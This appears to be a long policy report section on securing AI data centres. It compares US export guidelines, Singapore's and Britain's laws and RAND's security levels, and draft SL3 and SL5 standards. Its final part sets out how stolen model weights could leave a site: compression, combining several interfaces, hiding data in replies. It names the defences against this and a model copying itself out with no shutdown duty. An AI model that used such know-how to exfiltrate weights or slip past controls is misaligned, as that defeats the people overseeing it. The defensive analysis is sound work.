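The US guidelines are much more specific about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published them in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips and some model weights. BIS can approve a company in advance as a validated end user (VEU), so that suppliers can ship it controlled chips without applying for a licence each time. To get this approval for its data centres, a company would have to meet the conditions in the *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations).

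In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it. But the guidelines were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in late August 2026, and unless BIS formally removed them during the autumn, they were still there in December. A company could not rely on them to get chips, and BIS was unlikely to punish anyone for ignoring them. They are still worth studying because they are the most detailed set of conditions that a government has written for the security of AI data centres.

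The cyber conditions are based on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. A validated end user must meet FedRAMP High, the level for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It must also apply nine other controls, including round-the-clock guards, a security operations centre and tests in which people try to break into the building. An accredited outside assessor must certify compliance every year. The end user must also follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems, log how customers use its systems, and be able to detect tampering with hardware and software.

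Stricter rules apply to the weights of the most advanced models, which the regulations define broadly as unpublished models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. These weights must be on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data. The operator must work out how much data each interface to the weights needs to send for its legitimate purpose, and prevent it from sending more. If an interface could still leak the whole model within six months, the operator may offer access only through a narrow, well-defined set of requests, such as asking the model a question.

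For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the six-month limit works out as follows:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is around 25 pages of plain text per second. A popular chatbot sends its users much more than this in total, so it would have to use the narrow interface. An engineer's tool for inspecting a training run could probably stay below the limit. But the limit applies to each interface separately, so ten interfaces just below it could together leak the model in less than three weeks.

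BIS's physical conditions ban windows in the server core and require either a round-the-clock guard patrol or perimeter sensors, with a response within 15 minutes. The building must also meet three parts of the Defense Department's design standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The operator needs procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, which is a realistic concern for American hardware in a country whose government might shift its allegiance.

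Under the supply-chain conditions, the operator and the chip supplier must agree on a shipping plan with approved carriers, a record of who has held each shipment, anti-tampering measures and an inspection on arrival. The operator must report theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. It must also show that it does not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. It must dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that others can verify.

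The operator must have a plan for vetting everyone with access to the site or its systems. People who have worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an embargoed country should not have unescorted access, and those who have worked for a company based there need further checks on their continuing ties. Applied literally, the first condition would seem to exclude someone who once taught in a Chinese state school, while an engineer from a large Chinese technology company could pass after extra vetting. The operator must also run a programme to detect insider threats, which would have to cover employees who have no foreign history but have debts or a grudge.

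Some conditions go beyond security and limit what operators may do with their computers. A validated end user may not train one of the most advanced models outside a list of allied countries without permission from BIS, or rent out computing for such training to a company based outside those countries. Fine-tuning is allowed if it takes no more than 25% of the original training computation, so an operator outside the listed countries could use up to 10^26 operations to fine-tune a model that took 4 × 10^26 to train. The operator must also ensure that nobody uses the chips for certain foreign military purposes or for human rights abuses, which would be hard if a tenant used confidential computing to hide its work.

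BIS can respond to a breach by revoking the company's status or refusing it more chips, and US law allows other penalties. Losing access to more chips is a strong threat while a company is still expanding, but a much weaker one once it has all the chips it needs.

The guidelines also don't cover developers that build only in the United States, where the largest training sites are. These developers export nothing, so they need no such approval. The guidelines also allow companies to publish weights intentionally, even after spending heavily to protect them from spies.

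None of the conditions concerns what a model does on its own initiative. The limits on output would slow down a model that tried to copy itself out of the building, and the logs might reveal the attempt. But the conditions would not require the operator to be able to isolate the model or shut it down, or to show that a shutdown works.

### The UK bill

The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the bill's *Explanatory Notes* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025). The bill would add data centres to existing cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. It would not create a licence. Operators could open a site without asking permission and would take on duties once they came within the rules.

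Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* gives Britain's thresholds as 1 megawatt of rated IT load in general and 10 megawatts for in-house sites. The developer with the 50-megawatt training site would therefore be covered by the security regime in Britain, though not in Singapore. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the in-house threshold is higher because the failure of a modest in-house site affects the public less.

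An operator would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the networks and systems that support its data centre service, including cyber defences and ways to keep the service running. The department would explain the standard in a code of practice. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would carry out inspections, demand information and order improvements. If an incident had, or could have had, a significant effect on the service or its security, the operator would have to notify Ofcom within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Gowling WLG notes that this reporting duty is meant to cover serious near misses.

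It is less clear whether the developer would have to report stolen weights. A thief can copy a model without interrupting anything, so the duty to report would depend on how the government defines a significant effect on security, which it plans to do in secondary legislation. Under a narrow definition, the regime would apply to the training site but would not cover weight theft, the incident that matters most there.

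The fines would be larger than Singapore's for an international company, because Singapore counts only local turnover. Mondaq's guide to the new regime, *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, gives maximums of £17 million or 4% of global turnover for serious breaches and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones.

The bill entered the House of Lords in June 2026 and was due to begin its committee stage there on 1 September, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). The site expected it to become law late in the year and take practical effect around 2028. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a progress update, placed it at Report stage, when the whole House considers amendments.

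In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone used it as a weapon. Mondaq reports that the government resisted on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is a fair objection to a single national switch, but not to requiring each large data centre to be able to stop a particular model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the government's more modest proposal, an amendment of 19 October that would help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The details would again have to wait for secondary legislation.

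### The three regimes compared

| | Singapore: Digital Infrastructure Bill | United States: validated end user guidelines | United Kingdom: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Passed; due to take effect in 2027 | Still in the regulations in August 2026, but the government has said it will not enforce them | In the House of Lords in autumn 2026 |
| Who must comply | Security licence: colocation and cloud sites from 10 MW, and cloud providers with S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Environmental licence: most sites from 3 MW, including in-house ones | Companies that want advance approval to receive controlled AI chips | Data centres from 1 MW; in-house sites from 10 MW |
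| What they must do | Protect the service, prevent interruptions, plan for recovery and report incidents; details unwritten. Meet energy-efficiency limits under the environmental licence | Meet FedRAMP High and extra controls, limit access to weights, guard the building, secure chip shipments and vet staff | Take appropriate and proportionate measures; report incidents within 24 and 72 hours |
| Who checks | IMDA, or auditors it appoints or approves | Accredited assessors every year; BIS can audit | Ofcom |
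| Sanction | Up to S$1 million or 10% of turnover in Singapore for most breaches; suspension or loss of the licence | Loss of approved status, refusal of more chips and other penalties under US law | Up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover |
| Anything on how AI models behave | No | No; there are limits on where companies train advanced models and on who uses the chips | No duty to contain or stop a model; a government amendment deals with learning from AI cyber incidents |

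## How strong the required protection should be

The British bill would require "appropriate and proportionate" security, but what is appropriate depends on the attacker. A locked server room stops a burglar but does little against an intelligence service that has recruited the person with the key. A regulator therefore has to decide which attackers a site should be able to defeat before it can write security conditions into the facility's licence.

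### RAND's five levels

Most people who discuss this question use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024) of how attackers might steal weights and what would stop them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by resources and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts then estimated how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

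RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest security level where the expected attackers could feasibly use the method that the defence blocks. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the site should defeat | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; the usual physical security of a cloud provider |
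| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Tight control of who can use the weights; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on output built into hardware; FedRAMP High; four independent layers |
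| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence; eight independent layers |

The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. It might be able to run more than a hundred operations of the kind SL4 should stop each year, while saving its best people and secret software flaws for the few operations that matter most to its government.

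A strong defence in one area does not make up for a weak one in another. If a site has SL4 network security but lets cleaners into the server hall alone, a thief can bribe a cleaner. A regulator therefore can't average a site's scores across areas, or treat one certificate as proof that the site meets a security level. The US export guidelines require FedRAMP High, for example, but RAND lists that as one of several dozen measures at SL4.

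RAND defines each security level by the attackers it can "likely thwart", such as criminal syndicates, and estimates the minimum measures needed to do so. A regulator can check whether the measures are in place but has no good way to check whether they would work, because nobody can stage a realistic attack by a foreign state. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

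When RAND (2024) announced the study, it described the levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. A legislature that simply required "SL4" in a licence would be turning a disputed estimate into law.

### Why general security standards fall short

A regulator might prefer to rely on certificates that companies already have, as Singapore hopes to do. Two of the most common are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls. In a February 2026 gap analysis, the Foundation for American Innovation examined whether the assumptions behind these two, NIST SP 800-53 and several other standards hold in a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards were made for other environments, although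 many of their controls remain essential.

Much of the problem is that conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering or leaving the building, while in a training cluster enormous volumes of data move between accelerators inside it. This internal traffic is often too fast for normal monitoring tools, and the networks that carry it have no points at which to inspect it. A site's firewall could therefore pass an audit while an intruder on one server collects pieces of the model from neighbouring servers.

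The general standards also do not treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as distinct kinds of critical data. A company that protects its payroll records but lets hundreds of engineers read its checkpoints could perhaps still pass its audit. There is also no shared vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft or sabotage of a training run, so two operators might report the same event differently. Outside classified buildings, the standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the electrical and radio signals that equipment leaks and a spy can sometimes read. Buyers can normally leave a supplier whose security they dislike, but so few companies make the specialised hardware that an AI developer may have no alternative.

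The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with the strictest set of controls in the SP 800-53 family and writing an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue to a particular use. Its analysis leaves out inference and shared ownership, so further gaps may appear at a site like Abilene.

NIST does not yet have an overlay for AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, compares them with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay, and makes basic recommendations about the computing environment. A parallel project covers the rest of the site. SP 800-239 was still an initial public draft when comments closed on 25 September 2026, and a final version by early December would have been unusually fast. Even the final version will only be a preliminary step towards security guidelines, so a licensing authority could not certify a site against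 it.

Other groups are moving faster. In July 2026, a workshop run by NIST (2026) covered three projects in one session: CAISI's framework for an AI data centre security standard, RAND's SL3 standard, and the SL5 standard. These may eventually form successive levels of a single scale. If they don't, a regulator will have to choose between them.

### Draft standards for SL3 and SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) turns the third level into 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them to be introduced in stages over six to twelve months. They are much closer to what a licence needs than the 2024 report is, because an inspector can check them one at a time and record which are missing.

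The SL5 standard is less complete. Lisa Thiergart and five co-authors wrote version 0.1, dated March 2026, for the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology. About 100 people work on the Task Force's technical side, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. The acknowledgments name senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they may not all endorse the text. Their involvement makes the controls more likely to work in a real data centre. It also gives AI companies some influence over what their own licences might require.

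Thiergart has in mind an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, using infrastructure and secret access that its state has built up over decades. Few models have been worth such an effort. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, so a state with enough chips could have trained a dozen such models for $1 billion. The standard is mainly useful for a developer close to fully automating AI research, because someone who stole its model would gain a research workforce as well as a product.

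A particular theft might also cost less than a billion dollars. RAND notes that capable states already maintain collections of software flaws and tools that they reuse, so one more operation costs them far less than starting from nothing. An operator should not assume that a model is safe because it is worth less than the attacker's maximum budget.

The SL5 standard is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It sets out only what is new or different at SL5, and version 0.1 concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing shielded buildings and getting chip makers to add security features. A site would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which later versions will map in detail. An operator could therefore meet every requirement in version 0.1 and still fall well short of SL5.

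The Task Force wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A company would prepare its buildings and hardware in advance but would not have to work under the full restrictions until it needed them. The Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

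In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but it has since become more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that use one-way data links and mathematically verified components, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government could therefore demand SL5 for a military inference site well before it could reasonably demand it for a training site or a popular chatbot.

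### What developers have reached

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. This rating would mean that the companies can resist conventional attacks but remain exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. It is still an improvement on Belfield's earlier judgment that no company met SL3.

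*Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, but also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the rating may be generous because outsiders using a contractor's access is close to the insider problem that SL3 is supposed to solve.

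The companies are vaguer about their own security. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied to the Financial Times by calling for more investment against advanced state-backed threats, while OpenAI described model security as one of its main priorities and mentioned multiple layers of protection. In the replies ProtoThema reports, neither company claims a particular level of security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that experts are urging stronger safeguards, more government oversight and more investment.

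Developers also publish safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, which covered much more than security, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Many frameworks promise to act "as appropriate", some measure risk relative to what competitors are doing, and some have become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

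It would be hard to base a licence on promises like these. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. A developer that promises less also has fewer commitments it could violate. If a facility regulator adopted each company's framework as its security standard, the most careful company would face the strictest licence.

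### One level for every site, or several

A single required level would be the simplest rule. Every applicant would know what to build, and inspectors would not need to know which models a site held. But the level is hard to choose, because no training site could lawfully open today if the rule required SL5, while under SL3 a foreign state could still steal the world's most capable model from a site that fully complied.

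The alternative is to have tiers, so that some sites need more protection than others. Singapore's law uses size to decide who needs a security licence, and a regulator could also use it to set the level of protection. Electrical capacity is easy to measure and hard to hide. It is also a reasonable guide to danger at training sites, because only a very large site can train a frontier model in a useful time.

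Once a model has been trained, the size of a data centre is a poor guide to how much protection it needs. RAND puts the weights of a frontier model at terabytes, which fit on a few storage drives. A 5-megawatt inference site could therefore hold the best model in the world, while a 300-megawatt site might run only models that anyone can download, so guarding their weights would achieve nothing. A rule based on size alone would give the smaller site too little protection and make the larger one pay for protection it did not need.

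Belfield's plan ties protection to the model instead, with rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable. This matches the effort to the harm, but somebody has to decide when a model is capable enough to need stricter protection. The SL5 standard lets each organisation set the capability thresholds above which its models need SL5 protection. That makes sense in a voluntary standard, but in a licence it would let a developer avoid an expensive upgrade by setting its threshold high. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often describe their limits in terms that can't be measured, such as "severe".

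A regulator could set the thresholds itself and test models against them, but tests of a finished model come too late to protect its checkpoints. The US export guidelines avoid this problem by using training computation instead, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a run will take before it starts. But training methods keep improving, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in two years may be more dangerous than one above the threshold today.

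Attackers' capabilities also change. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers behind the five levels, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A criminal group with a very good hacking model might be able to do what only a state could do in 2024. A fixed list of controls in a licence would therefore slowly stop fewer attackers, even if the site and its models stayed the same. It would be better for the law to specify the kind of attacker a site must withstand and let the regulator revise the list of controls.

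The most workable arrangement would probably combine size and capability. Sites above a set size would have to apply for a licence, as would smaller sites that hold the weights of a model above a set capability. The required level of protection would then depend on the most capable model on the site. Until the regulator had test results, it would use the planned amount of training computation as a provisional measure of capability. This is more complicated than setting a single level for all sites, and the regulator would need people who understand both models and buildings.

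### A site that outgrows its licence

Suppose a 200-megawatt training site gets its licence in 2027. It meets SL3, which the regulator considers enough for the model the tenant is training. In 2028 the tenant wants to use the same halls to train a much stronger model that could do most of the work of an AI researcher. Foreign states now have a far better reason to break into the building, which has not changed since it was licensed.

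If every site needed only SL3, the licence would remain valid and the operator would have done nothing wrong. Tiers based on size would give the same result, because the site still draws 200 megawatts. Only a tier based on capability would require more protection, and it might require more than the operator can add at short notice. RAND estimates six to twelve months for SL3, but the SL5 standard includes construction and hardware measures that Thiergart expects to take years.

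The operator would then ask for a temporary exemption, and the regulator would find it hard to refuse. The chips at Abilene, for example, cost Oracle about $40 billion. If they stay useful for four years, each idle month wastes more than $800 million, and a six-month delay about $5 billion. The tenant could use some of that time to run weaker models, but the regulator would still face great pressure from companies, investors and any politicians who saw the project as part of a race with China.

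The regulator could reduce this pressure with two conditions in the original licence. The first would set the most capable class of model that the site may hold, so that the operator would need an amendment before anyone trained or loaded a stronger one. The tenant would then have to plan for the upgrade before spending money on the training run. The second would require any new site large enough for frontier training to be built with the parts of SL5 that take longest to put in place, even if it operated at SL3 for its first years. This would apply the Task Force's plan for quick activation to licensing, but it would make every large site more expensive, including some that never hosted a model dangerous enough to need SL5.

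A model can also become more capable than expected during training. Eight weeks into a twelve-week run, a checkpoint might do far better on a test of hacking ability than forecast. Weights that need SL5 protection would then already be in an SL3 building. Deleting them would waste two months of work, and moving them would create new chances for theft. The least bad response may be to pause the run, encrypt the checkpoints, cut outside connections and let only a handful of people near the machines until the regulator decides what to do. Stelling and colleagues argue for thresholds with a safety margin for this reason. The higher level would then apply to any run that might plausibly produce such a model, so some developers would pay for protection that turned out to be unnecessary.

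The operator of a rented site may not know what it is guarding. At Abilene, Crusoe has no obvious way to learn how capable OpenAI's next model is. A capability tier would therefore work there only if the law also required the tenant to tell the operator and the regulator, before training began, which tier its model belonged to.

### Cost, delay and help from the government

RAND expects cost and effort to rise significantly from one level to the next. Much of the burden at the upper levels is inconvenience to researchers, who could once open a model's weights from their desks but would have to work through a narrow interface or wait for a colleague to approve the request. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind. Some insisted that a developer could not secure its weights unless it cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical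 or unjustified.

Protecting research ideas would be more intrusive, because engineers can remember them and take them anywhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has a separate scale for protecting such ideas, and its top two levels could involve isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A facility licence could reasonably leave most of this to the developer, since the ideas exist wherever its researchers are.

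ProtoThema notes that tighter security could slow companies down while they compete to build stronger systems. A licence would remove part of this disadvantage because domestic rivals would have to slow down as well, but it would not affect rivals abroad. However, if a developer moves quickly and a foreign rival steals its weights, that rival benefits from research the developer paid for.

Companies may not be able to reach SL5 through spending alone. RAND wrote in 2024 that they would probably need help from the national security community, and Belfield expects them to need their government's intelligence and security agencies at the upper security levels. Vetting is the clearest example, because a private employer can check an applicant's references and interview former colleagues but can't search classified files to see whether a foreign service has recruited the applicant. Thiergart leaves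 open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. The possible remedies are classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers.

RAND's design for inference sites suggests that private engineers could build much of the technology. The vetting problem would remain, because an inference site also needs trustworthy staff.

If SL5 does need the government's help, a licence that requires SL5 should oblige the government to provide that help. Otherwise an operator could build everything correctly and still miss the standard because a security agency had not vetted its staff. Officials could also favour one company by clearing its employees first. Requiring the agency to decide by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal would limit both problems.

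The arrangement is harder to defend when the developer and the site are in different countries. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets inside the country. An American developer renting a foreign site might have to ask the local security service to vet the guards while regarding it as a likely thief of the weights. The developer might reasonably keep its strongest model at home, whatever licence the foreign site held.

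## Keeping model weights from leaving over the network

A thief who breaks into a data centre's computers still has to get the weights out. The thief could carry them out on a storage device, though guards and searches might prevent this, or send them over the network without anyone entering the building. Weights are far larger than the emails and documents that spies usually steal, so they take longer to send, which helps the defender. The SL5 standard, a voluntary draft, puts the weights behind several layers of isolation and limits how fast data can leave the innermost one.

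### Air gaps and weight enclaves

The outer layer is the SL5 Network, where a developer works on its protected models. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it can cover more than one site. Thiergart gives the example of a remote office in San Francisco, where researchers could use the protected systems but could not open a public website on the same machines.

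This network contains the weight enclaves, which are isolated areas for every system that needs direct access to the weights. These systems include those that train and run the models and those that researchers use to study the models' internal workings. Other work, such as writing code and testing weaker models, takes place outside the enclaves but still behind the air gap. An intruder who took over a researcher's computer would have to get into an enclave, take the weights out, and then get them across the air gap.

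A researcher who wants to change the software that trains a protected model can write and try out the code in the outer network. Before the code can run in the enclave, it has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered it since its approval. Computers in the enclave run only approved software, and the accelerators check the signature independently. Nobody may program interactively in the enclave, so even a one-line correction has to go through the whole process.

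Even with signatures, an attacker who controlled the host computer could leak data by running approved operations in an unexpected order, although each operation was harmless alone. Thiergart suggests having the chips' firmware check the order, or combining operations into larger programs that engineers have verified as a whole. It is not yet known whether either method is practical for ordinary training and inference.

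Sensitive commands need approval from two people. For operations on weights, at least one of them must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. This stops a bribed administrator from exporting a checkpoint alone, though two working together still could. The draft lets each organisation decide which commands are sensitive, with an emphasis on those involving weights and the keys that encrypt them. A licence would probably have to name the commands, because an operator could otherwise leave out those it found inconvenient.

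Training also needs vast amounts of outside data, in which an attacker could plant hidden instructions or misleading examples. All such data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where automated tools search it for attempts to poison or manipulate a model. Anything the tools flag or can't process stays in quarantine for human review.

People could not read all the data that the tools flag. If the tools flagged 0.01% of a 7-trillion-token training set, one person reading at a normal speed for eight hours a day would need about 4,400 days to read the flagged text. Thiergart therefore allows reviewers to check a sample, and accepts that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. An inspector could confirm that nothing bypassed the staging area but could not certify that the data leaving it was safe. The operator must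 at least record which version of the detector screened each batch, so that it can rescan old data when detectors improve.

Data travelling between sites on the SL5 Network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row at each connection. The devices come from different suppliers, so a flaw or back door in one does not expose the data. Each must meet a US government standard for cryptographic equipment (FIPS 140-3, Level 3). Any cable that carries an enclave's traffic out of the hardened part of a building also needs a protective conduit with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted. These precautions matter because the air gap is not a full physical separation. Once a cable runs between two cities, the network's separation from the outside world depends on encryption. Thiergart is unsure whether even several encryptors can protect a long-distance link against the most capable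 states.

### The limit on outbound data

Any of these layers could fail. An insider might help the attacker, and Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks as a possible attack. The last defence is hardware that limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an attacker controls all the software inside.

The shortest possible time for a theft follows from the size of the weights and the permitted rate:

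minimum theft time in seconds = compressed size of the weights in bits ÷ permitted bits per second

If a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes 8 bits, the weights come to 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A thief could copy them out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, or in about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. These times assume the worst case, in which the thief uses the whole connection continuously and nobody notices.

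A thief would compress the weights first. If they shrink to a quarter of their size and the regulator wants a theft to take at least two years, the calculation becomes:

2 × 10^12 bits ÷ 63 million seconds ≈ 32,000 bits per second

A token of plain text takes up roughly 32 bits, so this limit lets out about 1,000 tokens per second.

| Outbound limit | Theft time without compression | Theft time with fourfold compression | Text tokens per second |
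|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 31 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 31,000 |
| 32 kilobits per second | 7.9 years | 2 years | 1,000 |

Thiergart leaves the right threshold as an open question. A regulator would have to choose one, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions behind it.

The example assumes fourfold compression, which leaves 2 bits per parameter, but this may be too low. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, reduced a small model to about 1 bit per parameter, and after some retraining it did almost as well as the original on a test of general knowledge. A company that sells a model wouldn't compress it this way, because the model would need retraining before anyone could use it, but a thief might not mind. At 1 bit per parameter, the limit in the example would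 have to fall to 16 kilobits per second. Brown and colleagues think that large models may compress much further, which would lower the limit to a few kilobits per second. The evidence for that is weaker, because they measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals in a large model but did not test how well the model worked afterwards. A model nearly five times the size of the small one also lost much more of its test score when compressed, though they had retrained it on far less data.

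Two years may also be the wrong target. The US export guidelines use six months, which would allow about 127 kilobits per second in this example. Six months may be enough to protect a developer's commercial lead, since a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. Six months is less reassuring if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because an outdated model can still do that.

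A slow theft also gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of escaping detection as (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection and T is the number of days. If p is 0.1%, a two-year theft would still succeed almost half the time. If p is 1%, it would succeed about once in 1,500 attempts. An outbound limit is therefore much more useful at a site with good monitoring.

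The limit must apply to the model as a whole, as with the separate interfaces in the US guidelines. If a developer kept the same model in ten enclaves, each with its own 32-kilobit allowance, a thief with access to all ten could finish copying the weights in 73 days.

### Internal research

The limit suits a developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the use Thiergart has in mind. At 1,000 tokens per second, an enclave could send out about 86 million tokens a day. A person reads around five tokens per second, so 200 people would have to read continuously to keep up.

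AI agents need more of the allowance, and 20 of them would use all of it if each wrote 50 tokens per second and sent out everything it wrote. But most of this text does not have to leave the enclave. The operator can keep an agent's intermediate reasoning inside and send only the result. It can also have the protected model write a general plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside carry it out. If agents sent only finished programs of about 1,000 tokens each, they could send 86,000 a day.

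Enclaves would still be inconvenient for researchers who study a model's inner workings, because they often explore it interactively, trying one measurement after another. In an enclave they would have to package each new idea as tested and signed code, and they could not copy large sets of measurements to their own machines. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes placing approved researchers in an intermediate data centre next to the one with the weights. The operator would restrict what leaves each data centre, so researchers could perhaps have a less restricted connection to the model than the outside world does.

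### Public inference

A chatbot with millions of users cannot comply with SL5, because the standard forbids anything on the network that the public can reach. A developer that applied the standard to its best model today could not sell that model. Thiergart expects the most advanced models to earn more by automating research than by serving customers, so keeping them off the market might become tolerable.

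Even without the air gap, the outbound limit would prevent an enclave from serving many users. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At 32 kilobits per second, the example enclave could serve about 11,500 such users. Serving ten million users would require almost 28 megabits per second, and a thief with full use of that connection could take the compressed weights in 20 hours.

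One possible answer is to compress the text. In Redwood Research's design, an inner data centre runs the protected model and an outer one deals with users. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft would do little harm. Because the weaker model can predict much of the answer, the inner site sends only enough information to correct the weaker model's predictions, and the outer site reconstructs the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that uses versions of a small model adapted to different topics. It reduced chatbot text from about 17 bits per token to about a tenth of that. At 2 bits per token, the example enclave could serve about 180,000 users, which might be enough for a specialised service but not for a popular one.

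Redwood Research was more hopeful because it expected a developer's best model to produce about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. It reasoned that a company expecting much heavier use would have done better to spend more on training. But ten million users reading ten pages a day would get through a trillion tokens in about two weeks. The proposal also relied on an optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token. Its own small experiment got below 1 bit, but suggested that 0.1 was unlikely without further measures. The proposal estimated a 25% chance that the idea would cheaply force thieves to attack the building physically, and a 60% chance that it would be a useful extra defence.

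A more radical design would limit the protected model's output to yes or no. A weaker model outside the enclave would draft a reply, send the protected model ten questions about it and revise the draft using the answers. Each answer takes one bit, so even the 32-kilobit limit would allow more than 270 million replies a day. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on problems that the stronger model could solve and the weaker one could not. With the yes-or-no answers, the weaker model solved 23% to 72% of these problems on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

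These results are less impressive when compared with a control experiment in which the weak model answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it solved 6.5% of the problems that way and 7.9% with the strong model's help. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it did worse with help than without. The strong model was also given the correct answers, which it would not have when serving a real customer. Customers who paid for the strong model would get answers much closer in quality to the weak model's.

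The operator could check the text for hidden data instead of restricting it. A thief who controls an inference server can hide parts of the weights in ordinary-looking replies by subtly changing the wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning a sample of requests on a separate, trusted machine. This machine uses the same random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices, so its output should nearly match an honest server's. Small differences between computers still let the thief hide some data, but on an open model with 30 billion parameters the method cut the amount to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry. By the paper's calculation, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

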